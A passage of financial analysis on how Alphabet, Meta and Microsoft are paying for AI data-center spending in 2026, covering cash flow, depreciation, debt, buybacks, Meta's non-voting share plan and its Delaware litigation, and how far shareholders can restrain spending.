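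Legal costs reduced Meta's profit more than its cash. The settlement over teenagers' mental health reduced third-quarter profit at once, but Gerut reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, with the exact amount depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

Meta isn't about to run out of money. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, puts its cash and marketable securities at more than $82 billion. That would cover a shortfall of $2 billion a quarter for about ten years, or $20 billion a quarter for about one year.

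Microsoft has more room to fund AI spending from its profits because its software and cloud businesses bring in more cash than Meta's advertising, and its cash payments for equipment were smaller than Alphabet's. But The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports that its free cash flow fell 23% from a year earlier to $19.6 billion in the June 2026 quarter, although this was more than analysts expected.

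At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of data center leases that had not begun and so were not yet in its cash flow. This is equal to about 1.8 years of its operating cash flow. The payments will be spread over many years. The leases may bring in revenue from cloud customers, but Microsoft has to pay even if they don't.

### What filled the gap

Alphabet has raised far more than it has needed so far to cover its shortfall. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion through notes, a type of bond, and received $12.4 billion for new shares, some or all of which may already be counted in the June total. Its free cash flow that quarter was negative $9.1 billion, so the quarter's proceeds were about four and a half times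 the shortfall.

Most of the money must therefore be for later spending or for things that free cash flow leaves out, such as dividends and stakes in other companies. Alphabet invested $22.1 billion in private companies and similar assets in the first half of 2026, when its free cash flow was about $4.3 billion.

Alphabet also bought back no shares in the third quarter. Companies use cash to buy back their shares from investors, so stopping is one of the quickest ways to save cash. Meta had already stopped, which saved it $22.9 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That was almost as much as the $24.9 billion of long-term debt it issued in the second quarter. The new debt raised its long-term total from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion.

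Meta saved on staff too, by cutting about 8,000 jobs, or roughly a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026. It also relies heavily on paying employees in shares, which uses no cash at the time. Share-based pay rose to $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, from $9.0 billion a year earlier, while free cash flow was $13.2 billion. If Meta had paid that $13.7 billion in cash, its free cash flow for the half would have been slightly negative, months before it first reported a negative quarter.

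Not all of Meta's $13.2 billion in free cash flow was available for AI. The company also paid $8.7 billion of tax in connection with employees' shares and $2.7 billion in dividends, neither of which is subtracted in calculating free cash flow. That left $1.8 billion, so without new debt, Meta would have had to draw on its savings for almost any other large payment.

Microsoft has reduced its buybacks but not stopped them. It spent $7.4 billion on them in the last quarter of 2025 (*Earnings Release FY26 Q2*) and $4.6 billion in the next quarter (*Earnings Release FY26 Q3*). In the September 2026 quarter, dividends and buybacks together came to $10.2 billion, well below its free cash flow. Microsoft therefore had no immediate shortage of cash when it sold bonds in October, whereas such a shortage was part of the reason Alphabet and Meta borrowed.

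Meta expects to need more outside money. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) describes a company filing about three scenarios that Meta's board considered in May 2026. In those scenarios, Meta might have to start raising outside money that fall, and the total would reach hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. The scenarios were not commitments, but the sums are large compared with the roughly $133 billion of operating cash flow that Meta generated in the twelve months to September 2026. The board would have had no reason to consider raising that much if it expected advertising to pay for everything.

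### How profits stay high while cash runs out

Depreciation explains most of the difference between profit and cash. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, so buying $50 billion of servers uses $50 billion in cash but reduces profit by only $8.3 billion a year. The table compares a company that buys this amount once with one that buys it every year. It assumes that the company buys and pays for the servers at the start of the year, and that old servers are worth nothing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

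| | Buys once: cash paid | Buys once: depreciation | Buys every year: cash paid | Buys every year: depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 8.3 | 50 | 8.3 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 8.3 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 8.3 | 50 | 25.0 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 8.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 8.3 | 50 | 41.7 |
| Year 6 | 0 | 8.3 | 50 | 50.0 |

The company that buys every year has spent $150 billion by the end of the third year, but depreciation has reduced its profits by only $50 billion. Annual depreciation doesn't match annual spending until the sixth year. If the company increases its purchases every year, as Alphabet has done, annual depreciation stays below spending.

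In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. If it had subtracted the full $51.4 billion instead of the depreciation, its operating profit of $40.6 billion would have been a loss of $2.4 billion. That would understate its profit, because the equipment will be useful for years.

Depreciation charges will keep rising. Alphabet plans to spend about 60% of its 2026 capital expenditure on servers, or $120 billion if the total is $200 billion. Depreciated over six years, those servers alone will add $20 billion a year to Alphabet's costs, about an eighth of its annualized third-quarter operating profit. The other 40% will go to data centers and networking equipment, much of which will last longer.

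All this depends on how long servers remain useful. Alphabet assumed four years until 2023, when it switched to six. At four years, $50 billion of servers would cost $12.5 billion a year, compared with $8.3 billion at six. Meta said in January 2025 that it would assume five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that large technology companies were overstating their profits, because Nvidia's chips become outdated in two or three years. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said around the same time that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use.

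Both could be right, because a chip that is too slow to train a frontier model can still handle routine requests. The shortage of computing power also keeps old chips busy, so their value after supply catches up would be a better test of how long they stay useful. Changing a server's official life doesn't change the cash a company has already paid for it. But if chips wear out or lose their value early, the company has to spend cash on replacements sooner.

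AI spending may affect Microsoft's profits sooner than before, because the company has been buying more equipment with short lives. 财联社 reports that such equipment, mainly processors, made up about 75% of its latest quarter's capital expenditure, up from half a year earlier. Microsoft can start earning money from processors sooner than from land or new buildings, but it also has to write them off faster.

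### What 2027 would require of Alphabet

Alphabet's operating cash flow was $127.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $170 billion a year at that rate. Gerut writes that capital expenditure "is expected" to rise to $300 billion in 2027, but does not make clear whether that is Alphabet's own forecast. In July, Alphabet said only that it would spend more in 2027 than in 2026, and its chief financial officer has promised details with the fourth-quarter results.

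If the $300 billion figure is right, operating cash flow would have to grow by about 76% in one year to cover it. Operating cash flow grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. The table is a calculation, not a forecast, and its figures are in billions of dollars.

| Growth in operating cash flow in 2027 | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow after $300 billion of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
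| 0% | 170 | −130 |
| 13% | 192 | −108 |
| 30% | 221 | −79 |
| 50% | 255 | −45 |
| 76% | 300 | 0 |

If Alphabet's capital expenditure stayed at $300 billion a year and its operating cash flow grew by 30% a year, cash flow would cover the spending by 2029. The total shortfall before then would be about $92 billion, slightly more than the share sale announced in June 2026. If cash flow grew by 13% a year instead, it wouldn't cover the spending until 2031, and the shortfall would total about $268 billion. Further increases in spending would delay both dates.

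New data centers should also produce some of the growth. If Google Cloud's quarterly profit rose by another $7.5 billion, as it did in the year to September 2026, that would add $30 billion a year before tax, or 18% of Alphabet's operating cash flow. The growth needed is large but not absurd if customers keep buying at this rate, although some of what they pay comes from their own investors.

Much of the building is for cloud customers rather than research. If half of the $300 billion were for those customers, everything else, including machines for research, would cost $150 billion, which is less than Alphabet already generates. But dropping the cloud expansion is not realistic, because Alphabet would also lose the revenue the expansion was meant to bring in.

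Alphabet can cut only some of its planned spending. Rijo reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. That is more than six years of operating cash flow at the current rate, and Alphabet will have to pay some of it even if AI sales disappoint.

Meta has not published a forecast for 2027. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects technology companies' capital expenditure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending rose at the same rate from $140 billion, it would reach about $213 billion, which is $80 billion more than its operating cash flow over the past twelve months. A few years of such shortfalls would explain the sums in the board's scenarios.

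### Will search keep paying?

All these calculations assume that Google's older businesses keep growing. Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected for that quarter. David Wagner of the investment firm Aptus Capital Advisors described a fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise." Someone who once searched for running shoes and clicked on an advertisement may now ask ChatGPT instead, or read Google's own AI answer without clicking on anything.

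Google replies that AI makes people search more. According to Xinhua, Pichai said in October 2026 that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. That is good evidence that people aren't abandoning Google, but it doesn't fully answer the fear, because advertisers pay mainly for clicks, so revenue can grow more slowly than searches. If searches grew by 15% and revenue by 12%, for example, Google would earn almost 3% less from each search. Pichai didn't give the growth rate for searches.

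The available figures on clicks partly support the critics. Rijo reports that clicks on Google's search and similar advertisements grew by 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but by only 8% in the third quarter. Growth in clicks slowed while growth in searches sped up. AI answers may satisfy people before they reach an advertisement. Alternatively, many of the extra searches may be questions that no advertiser wants to pay for, in which case Google loses little from them.

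The Pew Research Center found evidence that AI answers reduce clicks on ordinary search results. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a standard result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. But the study didn't measure clicks on advertisements, and Google may show summaries mainly for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

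So far the slowdown in search growth has cost Google far less than its building program. If search revenue had grown by 19% in the third quarter instead of 12%, Google would have received about $4 billion more, while its quarterly capital expenditure rose by $27.4 billion from a year earlier. Google Services made an operating profit of $39.2 billion, slightly less than in the second quarter, but Google's capital expenditure for the quarter now exceeds that profit by $12.2 billion.

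A fall in search revenue would matter much more. At the third-quarter rate, search brings in about $253 billion a year. Losing a tenth of that would reduce revenue by $25 billion but cash by perhaps $20 billion, because Google would also pay less to partners such as phone makers. Alphabet's operating cash flow would drop from $170 billion to $150 billion before any tax savings, and would then have to double to cover $300 billion of capital expenditure.

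Courts could also weaken Google's hold on search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order that and let Google keep paying for default positions, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

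A complete ban on payments for default positions might have increased Google's cash at first. Evidence at the trial showed that Google paid more than $26 billion for these positions in 2021, and many people might have kept using its search engine without them. Sharing data could hurt Google more slowly, by helping AI companies build better search products and adding to the competition that investors already fear.

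In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for the technology that places advertisements on other companies' websites. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange, and she heard closing arguments on the remedy in November 2025. Advertising on partners' websites and apps brings in only about a tenth of Google's advertising revenue, and Google passes most of that money on to the partners. Even a forced sale would therefore reduce Google's AI funding much less than a loss of searches would.

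Meta won its main antitrust case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that the company still held a monopoly. The agency, which had asked the court to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, appealed in January 2026. Such cases move slowly compared with spending on AI. The government waited almost five years for a remedy after suing Google over search in October 2020, while Alphabet doubled its quarterly capital expenditure in one year.

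## Can shareholders and lenders make these companies spend less?

Shareholders and lenders have so far changed where Meta and Alphabet get their money more than how much they spend. Meta cut back once, in 2023, spending almost a quarter less on capital projects than it had planned the previous autumn. But its revenue had been falling as well as its share price, and by 2024 it was spending more than ever.

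### Spare cash and managers' freedom

The economist Michael Jensen gave the classic account of the problem in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Managers whose company has plenty of cash can build something without first persuading a bank or shareholders that it is worth building. Jensen argued that these managers tend to keep investing after they run out of good projects, because a larger company gives them more power and often more pay.

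His main example was the oil industry. The price rises of the 1970s left oil companies with far more cash than they could invest well. They kept drilling even though shareholders could have earned higher returns elsewhere, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of the department store chain Montgomery Ward, and Exxon went into office machines.

Jensen's remedy was for companies to borrow money and give it to shareholders. A company can cut its dividend in a bad year, but it can't skip an interest payment without risking bankruptcy. Once it has borrowed, its future cash goes to lenders, and managers have to ask investors to pay for their next project.

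Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than companies do, to mean the cash left after a company has paid for every project that earns at least what investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. By the usual measure, Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026. If all its data centers are good investments, it had no spare cash in Jensen's sense either, and managers were doing what shareholders should want. But if a third of its $51.4 billion of capital expenditure went to projects that will never earn back their cost, Alphabet wasted about $17 billion that it could have returned to shareholders. Nobody will know for several years which is closer to the truth.

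According to Jensen's theory, investors had little influence over Alphabet and Meta while advertising revenue covered all their spending, and should have gained some in 2026, when both companies began to need outside money.

### What investors can do

| Action | How it could reduce spending | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Shareholders can replace the directors who approve the budget | Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta |
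| Sell shares | A lower price makes executives and employees poorer | The company loses no cash |
| Sue | A court can block a transaction or award damages | Courts rarely overrule ordinary business decisions, such as how many servers to buy |
| Charge more for new money | Each new share or bond costs the company more | It works only if the company needs the money |

When shareholders sell, it affects a company more if it pays its staff in shares. Meta's share-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). If the share price halved, Meta would have to give staff twice as many shares for the same pay, or use more of its cash.

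Higher interest rates would do little to make a company as rich as Meta spend less, so lenders would have to refuse to lend at all. If Meta borrowed another $100 billion at 7% instead of 5%, it would pay an extra $2 billion a year in interest, or 1.5% of the cash its businesses generated in the twelve months to September 2026.

Credit ratings are a more practical limit. Meta plans to pay for its AI infrastructure with cash from operations, partnerships, new shares and "investment-grade debt", according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026). Rating agencies give that grade to borrowers they consider unlikely to default, and many insurers and pension funds can hold little debt rated below it. Meta's long-term debt was $80.9 billion at the end of September, slightly less than its cash and marketable securities. It has room to borrow more, but there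 is a limit to how much shareholder money it can replace with debt and still keep its rating.

In Meta's partnerships, lenders ask for protection against losses rather than a say in the budget. In October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a $27 billion joint venture to build Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, largely with money from bond investors. Meta rents the site and can leave after a few years. If it leaves and the site has lost too much value, it has to compensate the investors up to an agreed limit. This protects lenders if demand for AI is weak, but it doesn't stop Meta from building elsewhere.

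### Who has the votes

Zuckerberg controls about 60.6% of Meta's votes with 13.4% of its shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten, and he owns most of the Class B shares. He can elect every director without anyone else's support.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, with close to 12% of its shares. They can outvote everyone else only if they vote together, and their majority is smaller than Zuckerberg's. Pichai owns far too few shares to protect his job with his own votes, so he depends on their support.

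Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, and no shareholder controls the company. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the shares. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct secured the right to a board seat with less than 1% of the shares, around the time the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced his retirement. A campaign against AI spending could work the same way at Microsoft, but at Meta it could only persuade or embarrass Zuckerberg. However, Microsoft still has positive free cash flow, so it needs shareholders' money less than Google or Meta does.

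None of the three asks shareholders to approve its capital budget. Shareholders can submit advisory proposals, but American rules let a company leave out of the shareholder vote those about its ordinary business, which probably includes the number of data centers it builds. In proposals about AI, shareholders have usually asked for reports on topics such as misinformation, personal data or energy use.

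Outsiders also can't easily tell how unhappy Meta's other shareholders are. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, describes a proposal that Meta publish separate vote counts for each class of share, starting with its 2027 annual meeting. Suppose a proposal gets 30% of all votes and Zuckerberg casts his 60.6% against it. The other shareholders hold 39.4% of the votes, so about three quarters of their votes went to a proposal that appears to have lost badly.

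### Meta's retreat in 2022 and 2023

On October 24, 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter to Zuckerberg. Meta's shares had already lost more than half their value that year. Gerstner asked the company to cut staff costs by at least 20%, to reduce capital expenditure from about $30 billion a year to $25 billion, and to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse.

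Two days later Meta forecast that its capital expenditure would rise from about $32 billion in 2022 to $34–39 billion in 2023, and that losses at Reality Labs would grow. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. The table shows how the 2023 forecast changed, in billions of dollars.

| | Capital expenditure for 2023 | What else Meta announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 34–39 | Larger losses at Reality Labs |
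| November 2022 | 34–37 | 11,000 job cuts |
| February 2023 | 30–33 | Cheaper data center design, and another $40 billion for share buybacks |
| July 2023 | 27–30 | Savings on servers, and late projects and deliveries |
| October 2023 | 27–29 | Forecast of 30–35 for 2024 |
| Actual | 28.1 | |

Meta spent $8.4 billion less than the middle of its October 2022 range. Pressure from investors doesn't explain all of that reduction. Meta's revenue fell from a year earlier in each of the last three quarters of 2022, partly because Apple's new privacy rules made it harder to target ads at iPhone users. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates from almost zero to more than 4% that year. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect far in the future, and the metaverse offered mostly profits of that kind.

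Zuckerberg gave business reasons for the job cuts. In November, he said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online shopping to last. When he announced 10,000 more cuts in March 2023, he told staff to prepare for years of higher interest rates and a leaner economy.

The timing suggests that investors influenced the early cuts. Meta had known for months that advertising was weak, yet in late October it still planned to spend more. It lowered the top of the range two weeks after the share price fell, and by February it had cut the midpoint by $5 billion. Investor pressure doesn't explain the July cut, because by then revenue was growing by 11% and the shares had more than doubled since the start of the year. Meta attributed that cut to cheaper servers and to delays that moved some costs into 2024. Therefore, at most $5 billion of the $8.4 billion was cut in the months when investors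 were pressing hardest, and weak advertising must account for some of that.

Zuckerberg also chose which of Gerstner's requests to meet. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in all, but in 2023 Reality Labs' loss alone was more than three times the limit Gerstner had proposed for metaverse spending. Meta also continued its AI research. Its savings on servers came mainly from those for ordinary work, and it released two generations of its language models, LLaMA and Llama 2, during 2023.

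In April 2024 Meta raised that year's capital spending forecast to $35–40 billion, and its shares fell by about 10% in a day. This time it didn't cut back, and it spent about $39 billion, the top of the range that had alarmed investors in October 2022. Revenue was growing quickly again, and Meta didn't need outside funding.

### New shares without votes

By late 2025 Meta had decided it would need outside money for AI. Selling Class A shares would reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes. Buybacks had done the opposite, because each Class A share that Meta bought and canceled left other shareholders with fewer votes. Gerut reports that buybacks helped raise his share from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%, but Meta had stopped them to save cash.

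Zuckerberg was not close to losing his majority. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, lists companies through which he holds 315.8 million Class B shares. Those shares carry 3.16 billion votes, or 56.1% of the total, so Meta has about 5.6 billion votes. Zuckerberg's 60.6% is about 3.4 billion of them. He would fall to half only after Meta had issued about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, almost half as many as it already had. Gerut estimates that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before then.

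Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* that Zuckerberg nevertheless told a committee of directors he would not support any significant sale of shares that reduced his voting power. Since he can replace the directors, they could hardly ignore him. He also had other uses for his voting margin, because each Class B share he sells becomes a Class A share and loses nine of its ten votes. He had promised Meta shares to his philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and he faced a large bill if California adopted a proposed wealth tax.

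The committee met 33 times over eight months, and its three members at one point discussed resigning. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg asked for 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this "excessive" and offered a dividend just large enough to cover the tax. Meta would pay the dividend only if the tax passed.

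They settled on a dividend of one new share for each existing one. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the new Class C shares, which have no votes and go to all shareholders, and an agreement that limits Zuckerberg's sales of his own. The dividend separates part of each holder's wealth from the votes, but doesn't make anyone richer by itself. Someone with 100 shares worth $700 each would have 100 old shares and 100 new ones, all worth about $350 each. Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his Class C shares (10% of his total stake) at once without losing any votes. He can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares.

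Meta can also sell Class C shares to investors without reducing Zuckerberg's control. In the *Schedule 14C*, the board gives this as a reason for the plan, along with paying employees and buying other companies. It adds that the arrangement spares Meta the cost of a pay package for him, since he receives little or no salary or share awards because he already owns so much of the company.

Rijo quotes the committee's reason for the timing, which was that Meta should secure money "before competitors saturate various funding options". The committee said fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had made capital harder to get. It thought Meta had enough for its current needs, but management forecast that the company might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. This limit differs from Jensen's because investors who think Meta would spend their money well might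 still turn it away, having already given that money to its competitors.

Zuckerberg's companies approved the plan in writing on October 20, 2026. Delaware law required no other shareholder's consent, and Meta asked for none.

Six days later Meta set out how it would use the new shares. Almazora describes a plan to raise up to $95 billion, the largest stock sale in Meta's history. About $35 billion would come from Class A shares and preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. Up to $60 billion would come from Class C shares, which Meta would sell gradually at the market price once they began trading in early 2027.

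Dina values the shares that Zuckerberg could sell immediately at $23.8 billion, which implies that Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion. Raising $95 billion would therefore dilute existing shareholders' ownership by roughly 5%. The $35 billion part would reduce Zuckerberg's voting share by about half a percentage point if all of it ended up as Class A shares, so he was prepared to give up a little voting power.

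Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips to Meta, reportedly showed interest in buying up to a combined $5 billion of the Class A shares. They are unlikely to press Meta to spend less, since they profit when it buys more chips.

### The case in Delaware

On October 27 two funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes. Dina reports that they accuse Zuckerberg of having "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty, because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. They also argue that the committee wasn't independent. One member, DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu, has given at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax. Xu had told the committee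 about his friendship with Zuckerberg and said it wouldn't affect his judgment.

Meta replies that its board approved the plan unanimously on the recommendation of independent directors. It wanted a full trial before January 19, 2027, when the plan was due to take effect. In early November the court refused and set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*.

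Meta then agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues, and the trial will take place in April, according to Scott (2026) in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ*. The court had already combined ten shareholder suits into one.

The plaintiffs have some reason for hope. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the same court blocked a share plan designed to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, though it has let Cloudflare seek an immediate appeal. Meta has also backed down before. It proposed non-voting shares in 2016, when it was still called Facebook, but dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify in a shareholder suit. Google was able to issue non-voting shares in 2014 after settling a similar suit in 2013, but it then paid their holders about $522 million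 because the shares traded for less than voting shares.

The Delaware suit has delayed up to $60 billion of the planned $95 billion. The delay is unlikely to slow construction by itself, because Meta has large cash reserves and can still borrow. The court also cannot order Meta to build fewer data centers. But if it permanently blocks the Class C shares, Zuckerberg will face a choice the plan would have let him avoid, between building less, borrowing more and accepting fewer votes.

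### When share prices fell

Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22, 2026, the day after it published its third-quarter results. Phillips interprets the fall as a sign that investors were becoming wary of spending on data centers. Meta had raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast and declined to give one for 2027, saying only that it expected "to continue investing aggressively".

Investors had other reasons to sell. Meta reported that costs had risen by 68% and that its operating margin had fallen from 40% to 20%. Without the $9.9 billion legal charge that quarter, costs would have risen by about 36% and the margin would have been about 35%. Meta also announced the Class C shares on the day of the results, so the price may partly reflect shareholders' views of them.

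A week later Alphabet's shares fell much further. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) gives the closing price as $283.82 and cites estimates made during the day that the company had lost $480–511 billion in market value. Spending was again only part of the reason. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, had said that AI Mode earned less from advertising than ordinary search and was holding back growth.

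The loss of about $500 billion in market value was nearly ten times Alphabet's capital spending that quarter, but it took no cash from the company. It would also make raising money by selling shares only slightly more expensive. To raise $85 billion, about as much as it raised in June, Alphabet would have to sell roughly 300 million shares at the new price, compared with 262 million at the price a day earlier. Alphabet already has about 12 billion shares, so the buyers would own about 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%.

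Microsoft's shares rose after its results that week. Azure had grown faster than expected, free cash flow was positive, and capital expenditure was lower than Microsoft had forecast, though only because deliveries were late.

The selling then spread. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI and what it would earn. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

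Neither Alphabet nor Meta had responded to its negative cash flow by planning to spend less. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said with the October results that capital expenditure would increase significantly in 2027. These statements came before the November sell-off, so they don't show how the companies will respond to it. All three companies normally update their spending plans when they publish results, and the next results are due in early 2027.

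Even a company that wanted to cut spending quickly would have trouble doing so. Almazora, citing Reuters, puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion, roughly six times its planned capital spending for 2026. Some of these commitments last many years, and Meta has to honor them regardless of its share price.

### Do investors want less spending?

Some investors may worry more about a company spending too little than too much. Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. An executive who wants to spend has an obvious reason to say this, but share prices have sometimes supported his claim.

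Microsoft and Meta published results on the same evening in January 2026. Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for the year, far above the $72 billion it had spent in 2025, but its advertising revenue was growing faster than expected, and its shares rose by about 10% the next day. Microsoft had also spent heavily, and its shares fell by about 10%. Azure's growth had slowed slightly because Microsoft kept some of its scarce chips for its own products and researchers.

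In these cases, investors seem to have tolerated Meta's spending because its revenue was rising too. Meta's shares also jumped in July 2026 on news that it might rent out spare computing power, which would bring in more income from its machines without reducing their number.

*Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985), by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, found a similar pattern in American companies' announcements of spending plans from 1975 to 1981. Industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced plans to spend more and to fall when they announced cuts. Oil companies' spending on exploration was an exception, and Jensen used that result to argue that they were wasting money. On this evidence, shareholders accept large budgets as long as they believe the projects will be profitable.

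Investor pressure therefore depends on customer demand. While customers are waiting for computing power, a cloud company that builds less loses sales, and its share price may fall. If customers lost interest, the same shareholders would probably ask for cuts. Profits from an incumbent's older businesses protect its research from weak AI sales only while it can ignore those shareholders or pay for the research without their help.

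### Amount, timing or source?

Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast from $115–135 billion in January to $135–145 billion in October, and its free cash flow turned negative that year. Alphabet also raised its forecast during the year. Both companies might have raised their forecasts further if money had been easier to get, but the chip shortage and late deliveries would have limited their spending anyway.

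The effect on timing is limited to the Class C shares, one part of Meta's fundraising. Sources of money have changed much more. Meta and Alphabet used to spend billions of dollars a quarter buying back their own shares, and now they sell new ones and borrow. Existing shareholders bear most of the cost of that change, because they own a smaller part of each company and no longer benefit from buybacks. At Meta, they would also have had no vote on the new shares they were helping to pay for.

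Investors could force deep cuts in capital expenditure and still have little effect on research. Google's shared AI research costs far less than its data centers, and DeepMind already gets computing power ahead of cloud customers. If Google had to build less, it could keep giving DeepMind priority and give cloud customers fewer chips, though it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next generation of machines. Meta has no established cloud business to cut first, so a smaller budget would soon force it to ration chips among Muse, its advertising systems and its AI lab, and Zuckerberg would decide which got less.
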